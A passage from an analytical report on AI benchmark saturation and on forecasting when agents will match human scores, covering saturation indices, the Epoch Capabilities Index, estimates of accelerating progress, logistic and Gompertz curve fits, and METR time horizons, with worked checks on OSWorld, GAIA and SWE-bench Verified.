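The BrowseComp row applies the formula to five scores that developers reported in 2026 (93.3%, 91.5%, 90.8%, 90.4% and 90.1%). The last column repeats the calculation for every benchmark, using its full number of questions.

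Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise all look unsaturated. A larger error is somewhat reasonable, since scores also vary with prompts and settings, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. But nobody measured that variation and found that it matched a square root. When the team used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same saturation band, on a five-band scale from very low to very high.

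The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. The team reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation.

### Age, size and secrecy

Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend is not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 9 of 21 young benchmarks and 12 of 22 old ones. With those counts, the difference of about 12 points has a standard error of about 15, and it would shrink to about 2 points if two more young benchmarks had counted as highly saturated.

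Akhtar and colleagues also looked at each benchmark only once, so their study can't show how long any benchmark took to saturate or separate the effect of age from changes in how people write benchmarks. It may also miss the worst cases, because benchmarks that developers had abandoned probably lacked a current leaderboard. The study leaves out tests with images, so its results don't directly cover OSWorld or the picture questions in GAIA.

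In a statistical model that included all the properties, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

Private test sets gave no detectable protection against saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had one, too few to rule out a useful effect. A more balanced comparison, between benchmarks with open-ended answers (31) and those with closed formats such as multiple choice (28), also showed no meaningful difference. Benchmarks in several languages looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Having experts write the questions is the best candidate for a protective design. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar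 age, though here too the team could not fully separate the effect of the design from that of the benchmark's date.

Agents passed the human score on GAIA even though the answers to most of its questions were hidden, so hidden answers are a poor reason to expect a benchmark to last.

### Saturation, stagnation and human parity

Human parity means only that an agent matches a chosen group of people. An agent reached it on BrowseComp the day the benchmark was released, but BrowseComp scores still distinguished better agents from worse ones for at least another year.

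Stagnation means that the top models have similar scores, perhaps well below the maximum. On LiveBench, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. The models might all lack the same skill, or the questions might be too noisy to separate them, and in either case a better model could still score higher. Math-500 is closer to saturation, because a model that scores 99.2% can gain at most 0.8 points.

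The index can't distinguish these two cases. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so LiveBench gets a higher index value than Math-500 even though LiveBench's best score is 21 points below the maximum.

A benchmark can also look more saturated on the index because more developers have caught up with the leader, even if scores aren't close to the ceiling. Stanford HAI reports that on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the four best developers' models were within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the top model's expected share of votes against the fourth fell from about 64% to 54%.

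### Bursts of progress and shorter lifetimes

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public archive. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 of those with longer records, a clustering program sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time into three shapes.

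The largest group, 460 curves, rose fairly steadily. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat before rising sharply. More than a fifth of the curves had this last shape, so a year of flat scores is weak evidence that a benchmark will stay hard. BrowseComp would probably have followed this pattern had it existed in 2024, since GPT-4o and o1 scored under 10% on it and Deep Research then scored over 50%.

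The groups are rough. Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from its lowest value to its highest, so a curve may have levelled off far from the benchmark's ceiling, perhaps because researchers lost interest. The team also estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the archive held only about a third of record-setting results, and a record missing from the middle of a steady climb can make the climb look like a burst.

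Many of the largest gains on language tasks came in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language models improved suddenly then, while their benchmarks still had room for higher scores. If so, one jump in capability raised scores on many benchmarks at once.

Stanford HAI claims that benchmarks meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. It cites a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. It also reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. These figures are apparently percentages of the human baseline, since the same chapter gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a raw score of about 77%.

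These examples show fast progress, but not a trend in how long benchmarks last. Identifying a trend would require comparing the time from release to saturation across many old and new benchmarks. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI says more cautiously that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

One way to test whether progress sped up is to measure it on a scale that doesn't run out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with funding from Google DeepMind. Their method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

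score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%, and the slope (*a*) determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Originally, there were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took tests in common with each of them. The program isn't given a model's release date or how much computing went into it, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores themselves.

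The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to a growing collection of benchmarks, which Epoch AI counts at 41. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If the formula is right, benchmarks saturate sooner when models improve faster. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per index point, a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%. The climb from 12% to 88% takes 40 months if the best models gain 6 points a year, and 17 months if they gain 14.

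How much a sudden jump in capability raises a benchmark score depends on the current score. On the same benchmark, a five-point capability jump would raise a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 88% only to 95%. Someone who saw only the second change could easily underestimate how much the models had improved.

A single number can't describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. That is enough to follow the general trend, but a forecast for one benchmark could still be far off.

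### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's researchers have estimated the change of pace several times, using only the models that set a new record on the index.

| Models and method | Change of pace | Before (points a year) | After (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, one line with a bend | April 2024 | about 8 | about 16 | 1.95 |
| December 2021 to December 2025, one line with a bend | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
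| March 2023 to June 2026, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | September 2024 (set in advance) | 6 | 14 | about 2 |

(The original paper used a different scale, on which one unit is worth about 24 of today's index points.)

The uncertainty is large. The second estimate, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, rests on 17 record-setting models. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line in 90% of the samples by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one.

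Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which the pace of progress never changed. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. For real models, they estimated a ratio of 1.95, just below the twofold change they had set as the detection threshold. That test alone does not justify high confidence that progress sped up.

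Stronger evidence came from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared their predictions with later results. It used four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

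In Epoch AI's latest update, with data from September 2026, the index has risen along a straight line since the first reasoning models came out two years earlier. On the day those models appeared, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The acceleration therefore looks like a jump followed by a faster but steady climb.

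A forecaster who missed the change in pace would have made only a small error at first, but the error would have grown with time. Ho and colleagues found that a trend fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the models of the following year. The line through the non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

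### Reasoning models, computing or the choice of benchmarks

The release of the first reasoning models fits the timing of the estimated bend reasonably well. o1-preview and o1-mini came out in September 2024, five months after the bend and just outside its 90% interval. This gap is less important than it seems because the method requires the two parts of the line to meet. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting line would have to steepen before then to reach them.

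The scores of non-reasoning models are harder to explain this way. According to Epoch AI, the best of them rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, but reached 137.6 a year later, so something other than reasoning seems to have improved too. The small gain in the first year depends heavily on GPT-4's starting score, which could be anywhere from 121 to 130. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9, and the gain would be much larger if measured from that level.

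One way more computing could have raised scores is by allowing bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would account for a little over half of the yearly rise, which leaves a large share for bigger runs, though their range for methods is wide, from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Bigger runs could explain the acceleration only if they started growing faster around 2024, and the estimate doesn't address that.

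Developers can also let a model use more computing on each question. OpenAI's "Pro" versions do this, and they beat the standard versions on the index by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. At the current pace, the index rises three points in less than three months. The comparison understates the effect of extra computing, because the standard versions also write out long chains of reasoning, which GPT-4o did not. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per question and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

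If the cause was a rapid increase in spending on new methods, the faster pace might not last. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers started from very low spending on these methods and that further increases will become much more expensive. The index showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026. Claude Fable 5's record then stood through August, when the trend line was about 2.5 points above it, but that gap is within the normal scatter.

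Progress also shows signs of accelerating further. Globaia reports that METR, which tests AI agents, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. The estimate includes unreleased models, and METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

The choice of benchmarks may also explain part of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues took theirs from a collection that favors widely used benchmarks that are not yet saturated, and scores on those tend to be rising. This would badly distort a simple average of scores. It affects the index less, because the index accounts for each benchmark's estimated difficulty, so a high score on an easy test adds little.

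The analysis by Ho and colleagues can be skewed if its benchmarks favor the skills developers are working on. Seventeen of the benchmarks they list came out after the first reasoning models, when developers were concentrating on mathematics and programming. Both fields are convenient for reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers automatically. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration also draw mostly on these two fields.

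Scores on WeirdML, the exception, rose at a constant rate. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not concentrated on. Its results support the idea that progress sped up mainly where developers aimed for it. However, only about a year of WeirdML scores come from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

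Programs also grade GAIA and OSWorld, so it is reasonable to expect the faster pace to extend to agent benchmarks, but their scores can't confirm it. WebArena came out only nine months before the change in April 2024, and OSWorld came out that month, so there is almost no record of how fast agents were improving on either before then.

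## Forecasting scores by fitting curves

The simplest way to forecast when agents will reach the human score on a benchmark is to draw a curve through past scores and extend it until it reaches that level. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which scores it passes through, and whether agents keep improving at the same pace.

### Why an S-curve

A straight line fitted to rising scores eventually predicts a success rate above 100%, which is impossible. Scores also tend to rise slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of difficulty that any one benchmark covers. When nearly all of a benchmark's tasks are too hard for current models, or nearly all are easy, a better model scores about the same as a worse one.

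The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links a model's capability *C* to its score *p* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and slope *a*, has this S shape. It can be rearranged as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*).

The left side is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is −2.2 for a score of 10%, 0 for 50% and 2.2 for 90%. If capability rises by a constant amount each month, so does the logit. Plotting the logit instead of the score then turns the S-curve, called a logistic or sigmoid curve, into a straight line that is easy to extend.

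Tasks with many steps are another cause of S-curves. Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake fails the task, and mistakes are independent. If successive models each halve the per-step chance of a mistake, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the success rate rises from 1% to 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. This is close to a Gompertz curve, which takes longer than a logistic curve to approach its ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart when scores are low, but they lead to quite different forecasts of when models will reach a human score of 92%.

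### OSWorld and GAIA from two scores each

At the end of 2024, a forecaster had two clear data points for OSWorld, 12.24% in April and 24.5% in December. A straight line through them rises 1.53 percentage points a month and reaches the students' score of 72.36% around July 2027.

In logits, the two scores are −1.97 and −1.13, a rise of 0.106 a month. The human score is 0.96, which is 2.09 above the second score. At 0.106 a month, agents would reach it in about 20 months, around August 2026. The logit forecast is almost a year earlier than the straight-line forecast because an S-curve gets steeper until it reaches 50%.

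Agents passed the students' score between October 2025 and April 2026, so the logit forecast was four to ten months late and the straight-line forecast was more than a year late. The logit method gives 54% for December 2025, but Agent S3 scored 72.6% that month.

On GAIA, the same method was too optimistic. Scores rose from 15% in November 2023 to 65.12% at the end of 2024, or from −1.73 to 0.62 in logits. The human score of 92% is 2.44 logits. Extending the line reaches the human score in about November 2025 and 97% by mid-April 2026. The best actual score by mid-April was 92.36%, so the forecast was at most about five months early, or seven if only the clear lead of June 2026 counts.

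A straight line would have done worse on GAIA as well, with a crossing in about August 2025 and scores above 100% from October.

Both forecasts were wrong because the pace of improvement changed. Measured in logits, OSWorld scores rose about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2024, while GAIA scores rose about a third more slowly after 2024 than before. The method assumes a constant pace, which can't be checked with only two data points.

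### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

A forecaster can get more data by using scores from other tests, if those scores help predict how agents perform. The main early evidence that they do came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and computed the principal components, which are weighted combinations of test scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%.

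The first component is roughly an average of all the tests. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly to programming. Ruan and colleagues used the three, *S*₁ to *S*₃, to predict a model's score *p* on a harder benchmark:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃.

Within a model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, the components also rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor predictor of a model's score.

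The team tested the method on agents using AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. It fitted the formula to the weaker models and held out the top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The formula predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though they were more than ten points above those of the weaker models. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had a large weight in both predictions.

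That is only three held-out scores from two models. The formula also needs a model's scores on the simpler tests, so it can estimate a missing agent score for an existing model. It can't predict when a model with those test scores will appear.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, applied the idea to GAIA. From nearly 60,000 questions in 19 tests that don't involve agents, they picked the 100 whose results best tracked models' GAIA scores. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $63 on GAIA's 165 public questions and about a dollar on the 100 substitutes. To check the predictions, they left out each of 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score.

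The method's average error was 5.8 points on GAIA, the largest of the four agent benchmarks tested, and 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Between the end of 2024 and April 2026, the best GAIA score rose by about 1.8 points a month, so an error of 5.8 points equals roughly three months of progress. Given two models, the method picked the one with the higher GAIA score 83% of the time.

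All 14 models ran in the same scaffold, so these results don't include the differences in elicitation that affect leaderboard scores. The models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5, were also released close together, so this tests filling gaps in existing results rather than forecasting. Song and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for models with a different design or training method.

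Some of the chosen questions predict scores well for no obvious reason. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain only text, 65 involve images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. But the link between image questions and programming scores could disappear if developers improve their models' vision but not their programming.

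### From release date to benchmark score

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used this idea to make dated forecasts for agents. They wanted to predict the performance of the best agent at a given time rather than the average one. They compared two kinds of method. Here, σ(*x*) denotes the S-curve 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

A one-step method fits the S-curve directly to a model's release date:

score = σ(*a* + *b* × date).

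A two-step method first fits a straight line from the date to a general measure of capability, and then an S-curve from capability to the score:

capability = *c* + *d* × date

score = σ(*a* + *b* × capability).

They tried two measures of capability, the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method and the Elo rating from the voting site Chatbot Arena. Each could also start from training compute instead of the date, which makes six methods in all.

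Substituting the two-step method's line from date to rating into its curve from rating to score again gives an S-curve in the date. The advantage of two steps is that each can use different data. The line can include leading models that nobody has run on the target benchmark, while the curve can use weaker or older models that already have scores on it.

The team backtested the methods on 38 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave an error of 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Adding an intermediate step reduced the error to 0.095 with Elo and 0.082 with the principal component. For the actual forecasts, the team chose Elo over the more accurate principal component, partly because Elo ratings are available for most leading models.

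The backtest is weaker evidence for agent benchmarks than for others. The leaderboard's six benchmarks test skills such as following instructions, mathematics and general knowledge, and the models answer without tools or scaffolds.

Pimpale and colleagues published two sets of forecasts to allow for differences in elicitation. The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold and no extra computing per question. For SWE-bench Verified, they are based on the team's own runs of 17 models. The high-elicitation forecasts use the best reported scores. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% in January 2028, and the high-elicitation forecast reaches it in March 2026.

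### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

Epoch AI lists the best scores at the end of 2025 on the three benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues covered. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
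|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts are the right ones to compare with record scores. The one for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. The forecast curves reach 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in about October 2025 and 82% on Cybench in about July 2026, so agents were around three months behind schedule on SWE-bench Verified and more than six months ahead on Cybench.

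Cybench is small, so part of the forecast's error on it may be due to chance. According to Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, the 82% came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. The standard error is about six points, but the forecast missed by 16, more than twice that.

RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast because nobody had published scores from more elaborate scaffolds, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast. The score of 1.13 also comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Even so, the forecast predicted that agents would reach expert level, a score of 1, in about December 2026, and they passed it a year earlier.

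Very different methods produced forecasts that were too high for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters in a survey gave a median of 88% for the end of 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's own scenario was about ten points too high for mid-2025. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, because it estimates that only 5–10% of the problems are flawed. But 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run on the benchmark, so a single agent would have had to match all of those models combined to score the forecast 87%.

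Pimpale and colleagues refitted their curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data, which gave wide ranges for their forecast dates. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the 95% range ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert level on RE-Bench, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that range, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use to anyone planning for 2026. Resampling also captures only the uncertainty from having few scores, not the chance that the S-curve is the wrong shape or that the pace will change.

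The team warned about this, noting that nearly all its data came from models trained before reasoning models changed how developers use computing power. Some of its members thought even the high-elicitation forecasts were too cautious, and they were right about Cybench and RE-Bench. The team did not cover GAIA or OSWorld, though it named both as notable agent benchmarks, so its record provides no direct evidence about either.

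A later two-step forecast, by Cotra, used a better measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra predicted that the record would be 169 at the end of 2026, about a year's growth above Gemini 3 Pro's 154. Epoch AI publishes a fitted S-curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 169 corresponds to about 85%. Cotra lowered this to about 80% because progress would probably slow near the top. The S-curve already flattens there, so the adjustment makes sense only if the curve is too optimistic at that end. The index prediction looks accurate so far. The trend line was at about 165 in August 2026 and, at 14 points a year, would reach about 170 by the end of December.

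### Tests on later and stronger models

A curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an S-curve fitted to one model's accuracy over its first 80,000 training steps on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. Extended to 1.4 million steps, the curve overestimated accuracy by 11 points. On Winogrande, another common-sense test, the same kind of curve was about two points too low.

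*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that estimate a model's full score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. They work well when the new model resembles the ones used for fitting. When fitted to weaker models and tested on the top 30%, most did worse than averaging the new model's results on randomly chosen questions. Forecasting the frontier means predicting models better than any in the data, so the small errors in *PACE* may not carry over to much stronger models.

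Results over time are more encouraging, at least for some skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of open models on the same six leaderboard benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used. They estimated the score that 98% of models stay below for each amount of training compute, and used an S-curve to describe how that score rises as compute increases. They fitted the curve to data from one period and tested it on the next, usually three months later.

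On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same amount of training computing. In 2025 developers began to focus training on computer use as well as mathematics, so OSWorld probably resembles the mathematics benchmark more than the four stable ones. The test was also fairly easy, because Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at amounts of computing that both periods had in common, not on models trained with more computing than before.

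### What breaks a fit

One weakness of curve fitting is that there are few frontier scores, so a single score can move the forecast by years. On BrowseComp, a logit line through Deep Research's 51.5% (April 2025) and GPT-5's 54.9% (August 2025) reaches 90% in the middle of 2030. Replacing GPT-5's score with GPT-5.2 Pro's 77.9% (December 2025) moves that date to June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro had passed 90% by 28 May 2026.

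Noise in the scores adds to the problem. OSWorld's two scores from 2024 have standard errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points, which give the August 2026 forecast a 95% range of about 11 months either way. Noise alone could therefore explain the late forecast, although the true range is somewhat narrower because both agents faced the same tasks. For GAIA, the range is less than three months either way, since its two scores are far apart and the second is much closer to the target, so noise is a poor explanation for a crossing as late as April 2026.

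With so few points, the data also can't show which curve is right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five well-known tests, with seven to ten points for each test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three fitted about equally well by a standard criterion. On two mathematics tests, the straight line fitted best, although scores can't keep rising in a straight line.

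The logit formula also assumes a ceiling of 100%, but faulty tasks may keep even a perfect agent below that. For a ceiling *c*, the formula becomes ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)), and forecasts of scores near the ceiling are very sensitive to *c*. On GAIA, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% delays the forecast date by about four months. The table applies several curves to the same pairs of scores from OSWorld and GAIA.

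| Curve | OSWorld reaches 72.36% | GAIA reaches 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2027 | August 2025 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | August 2026 | November 2025 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 90% (OSWorld) or 95% (GAIA) | October 2026 | March 2026 |
| Gompertz, ceiling of 100% | May 2027 | March 2026 |
| Actual crossing | October 2025 to April 2026 | By April 2026 |

A lower ceiling or a Gompertz curve nearly eliminates the error on GAIA but increases it on OSWorld. Someone who chose the curve after seeing GAIA's result would therefore have forecast OSWorld less accurately.

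The ceiling is also hard to know in advance. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, which suggests a ceiling near 90%. But the best verified score reached 90.2% in July 2026, perhaps because the OSWorld team had repaired some tasks by then or because some faulty tasks accept an agent's answer anyway. About another 10% of the tasks use live web pages, so the ceiling can move as websites change. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI puts the maximum score at about 1.82, although the expert score of 1 can look like the ceiling. A curve capped at 1 could never have predicted a score of 1.13.

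Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from the data, but a few early scores provide little information about it. Ruan and colleagues allowed any value from 80% to 100%, and in most cases the best fit was 100%. Krakauer's fits gave plausible ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but an impossible 104% for HumanEval.

The choice of curve matters even more for a measure with no natural maximum. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, estimating its ceiling from the data. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth was already slowing. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so time horizons would at most double from their mid-2025 level. METR had fitted an exponential curve to very similar data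 and reported that it explained 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues present their curve to show how fragile these extrapolations are, not as a forecast.

The hardest problem is a change in training method. It can alter the pace of progress, as it probably did for OSWorld, and break the link between general capability and scores on a particular benchmark, which two-step methods rely on. Krakauer found that a single component explained 92% of the variation between models on four tests in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. The later figure rests on just four models, so it is only tentative evidence that the link has weakened. If it holds up, a model's overall rating now predicts its score on any one benchmark less well than it did when Ruan and colleagues wrote.

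One response is to give each training method its own curve. Ge and colleagues tried this too, multiplying an S-curve for basic capability by another for reasoning. In their fit, growth in basic capability slows from November 2024 and growth in reasoning slows from June 2026. Separate curves can describe a past change of method, but they don't predict when the next one will happen. Forecasters can also drop the scores from before the change, but that leaves even fewer points to fit.

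*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well for trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. But that trend ran for decades, which averaged out the effects of many inventions. An agent benchmark may last only two or three years, so a single new training method can determine whether the forecast is too early or too late.

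## Forecasting from the length of tasks

A new benchmark has few past scores, so another method estimates the pace of progress from METR's time horizons, which go back to models from 2019. The forecaster works out the length of task that agents must handle to match the human score, then counts how many times the current time horizon must double to reach that length.

### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures an agent's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the task's length. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

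If *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* the length of the task and *h* the agent's horizon, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* log₂(*h*/*t*).

The term log₂(*h*/*t*) is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of one hour, an agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

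A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon METR first gave for GPT-5, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run on the rest.

### From software to computer use

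METR's tasks are nearly all about software, so the horizons measured on them may not apply to other work. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, used OSWorld to make this objection. In May 2025, the best agents had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks. With a slope of 0.6, such an agent should succeed on 95% of tasks that take people 112 seconds, the students' median time on OSWorld. The best OSWorld score at the time was 42.5%. Ho also cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, in which the same method gives chess computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days.

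Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study, largely agreed in a comment on the essay. He added that the growth rate also varied between domains, but predicted that benchmarks closer to economically valuable work would be harder by a constant factor and improve at similar rates. If so, a forecaster can still use the doubling time for software tasks, as long as the starting horizon comes from the kind of task being forecast.

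METR tested this idea in July 2025 on nine benchmarks from several domains. For most of them, it had access only to published scores, not the result of each attempt, so it estimated the horizon at which the formula would reproduce the score, given how long the tasks take people. Because a single overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for OSWorld, which is typical of METR's own software tasks.

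Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, partly because models were bad at reading screens, but the horizons were growing at similar rates.

### The OSWorld crossing in hindsight

Agents have already passed the human score on OSWorld, so this method can be checked against that result. The students took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, so each success took about 112/0.7236 = 155 seconds of human work. A score of 72.36% corresponds to log-odds of 0.96. If every task takes 155 seconds and each doubling of an agent's horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds, the agent needs a horizon 1.6 doublings longer than the tasks, which is 155 × 2^1.6 seconds, or about 8 minutes.

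In March 2025, the best agents had a computer-use horizon of about 2 minutes and needed two more doublings, to about 8 minutes, to match the students. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, they would have matched them in May 2026. At the pace since 2024, about one doubling every four months, they would have done so in November 2025. The faster pace gives a date within the actual range of October 2025 to April 2026, and the slower pace gives a date a few weeks after it.

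That is a good result, but small changes to the assumptions move the dates by months. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the two-minute starting point.

| Assumption | Horizon needed | Crossing at 4 months per doubling | Crossing at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks 155 seconds, slope 0.6 | 7.9 minutes | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| No correction for human failures (112 seconds) | 5.7 minutes | September 2025 | January 2026 |
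| Half the tasks 39 seconds, half 620 seconds | 11.5 minutes | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Slope 0.4 | 13.7 minutes | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| Slope 1.0 | 5.0 minutes | August 2025 | December 2025 |

The third row shows that an agent needs a longer horizon to get the same score when task lengths vary than when every task is assumed to be the same length. Once the agent can do most of the short tasks, getting better at them adds little to its average score, while the long tasks keep that average down.

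The starting point is also uncertain. For tasks that take 155 seconds, a two-minute horizon corresponds to a score of 44.5%, slightly above the top leaderboard score of 42.5% when Ho wrote in May. Starting instead from 42.5% in May moves the two forecasts to mid-January and late July 2026.

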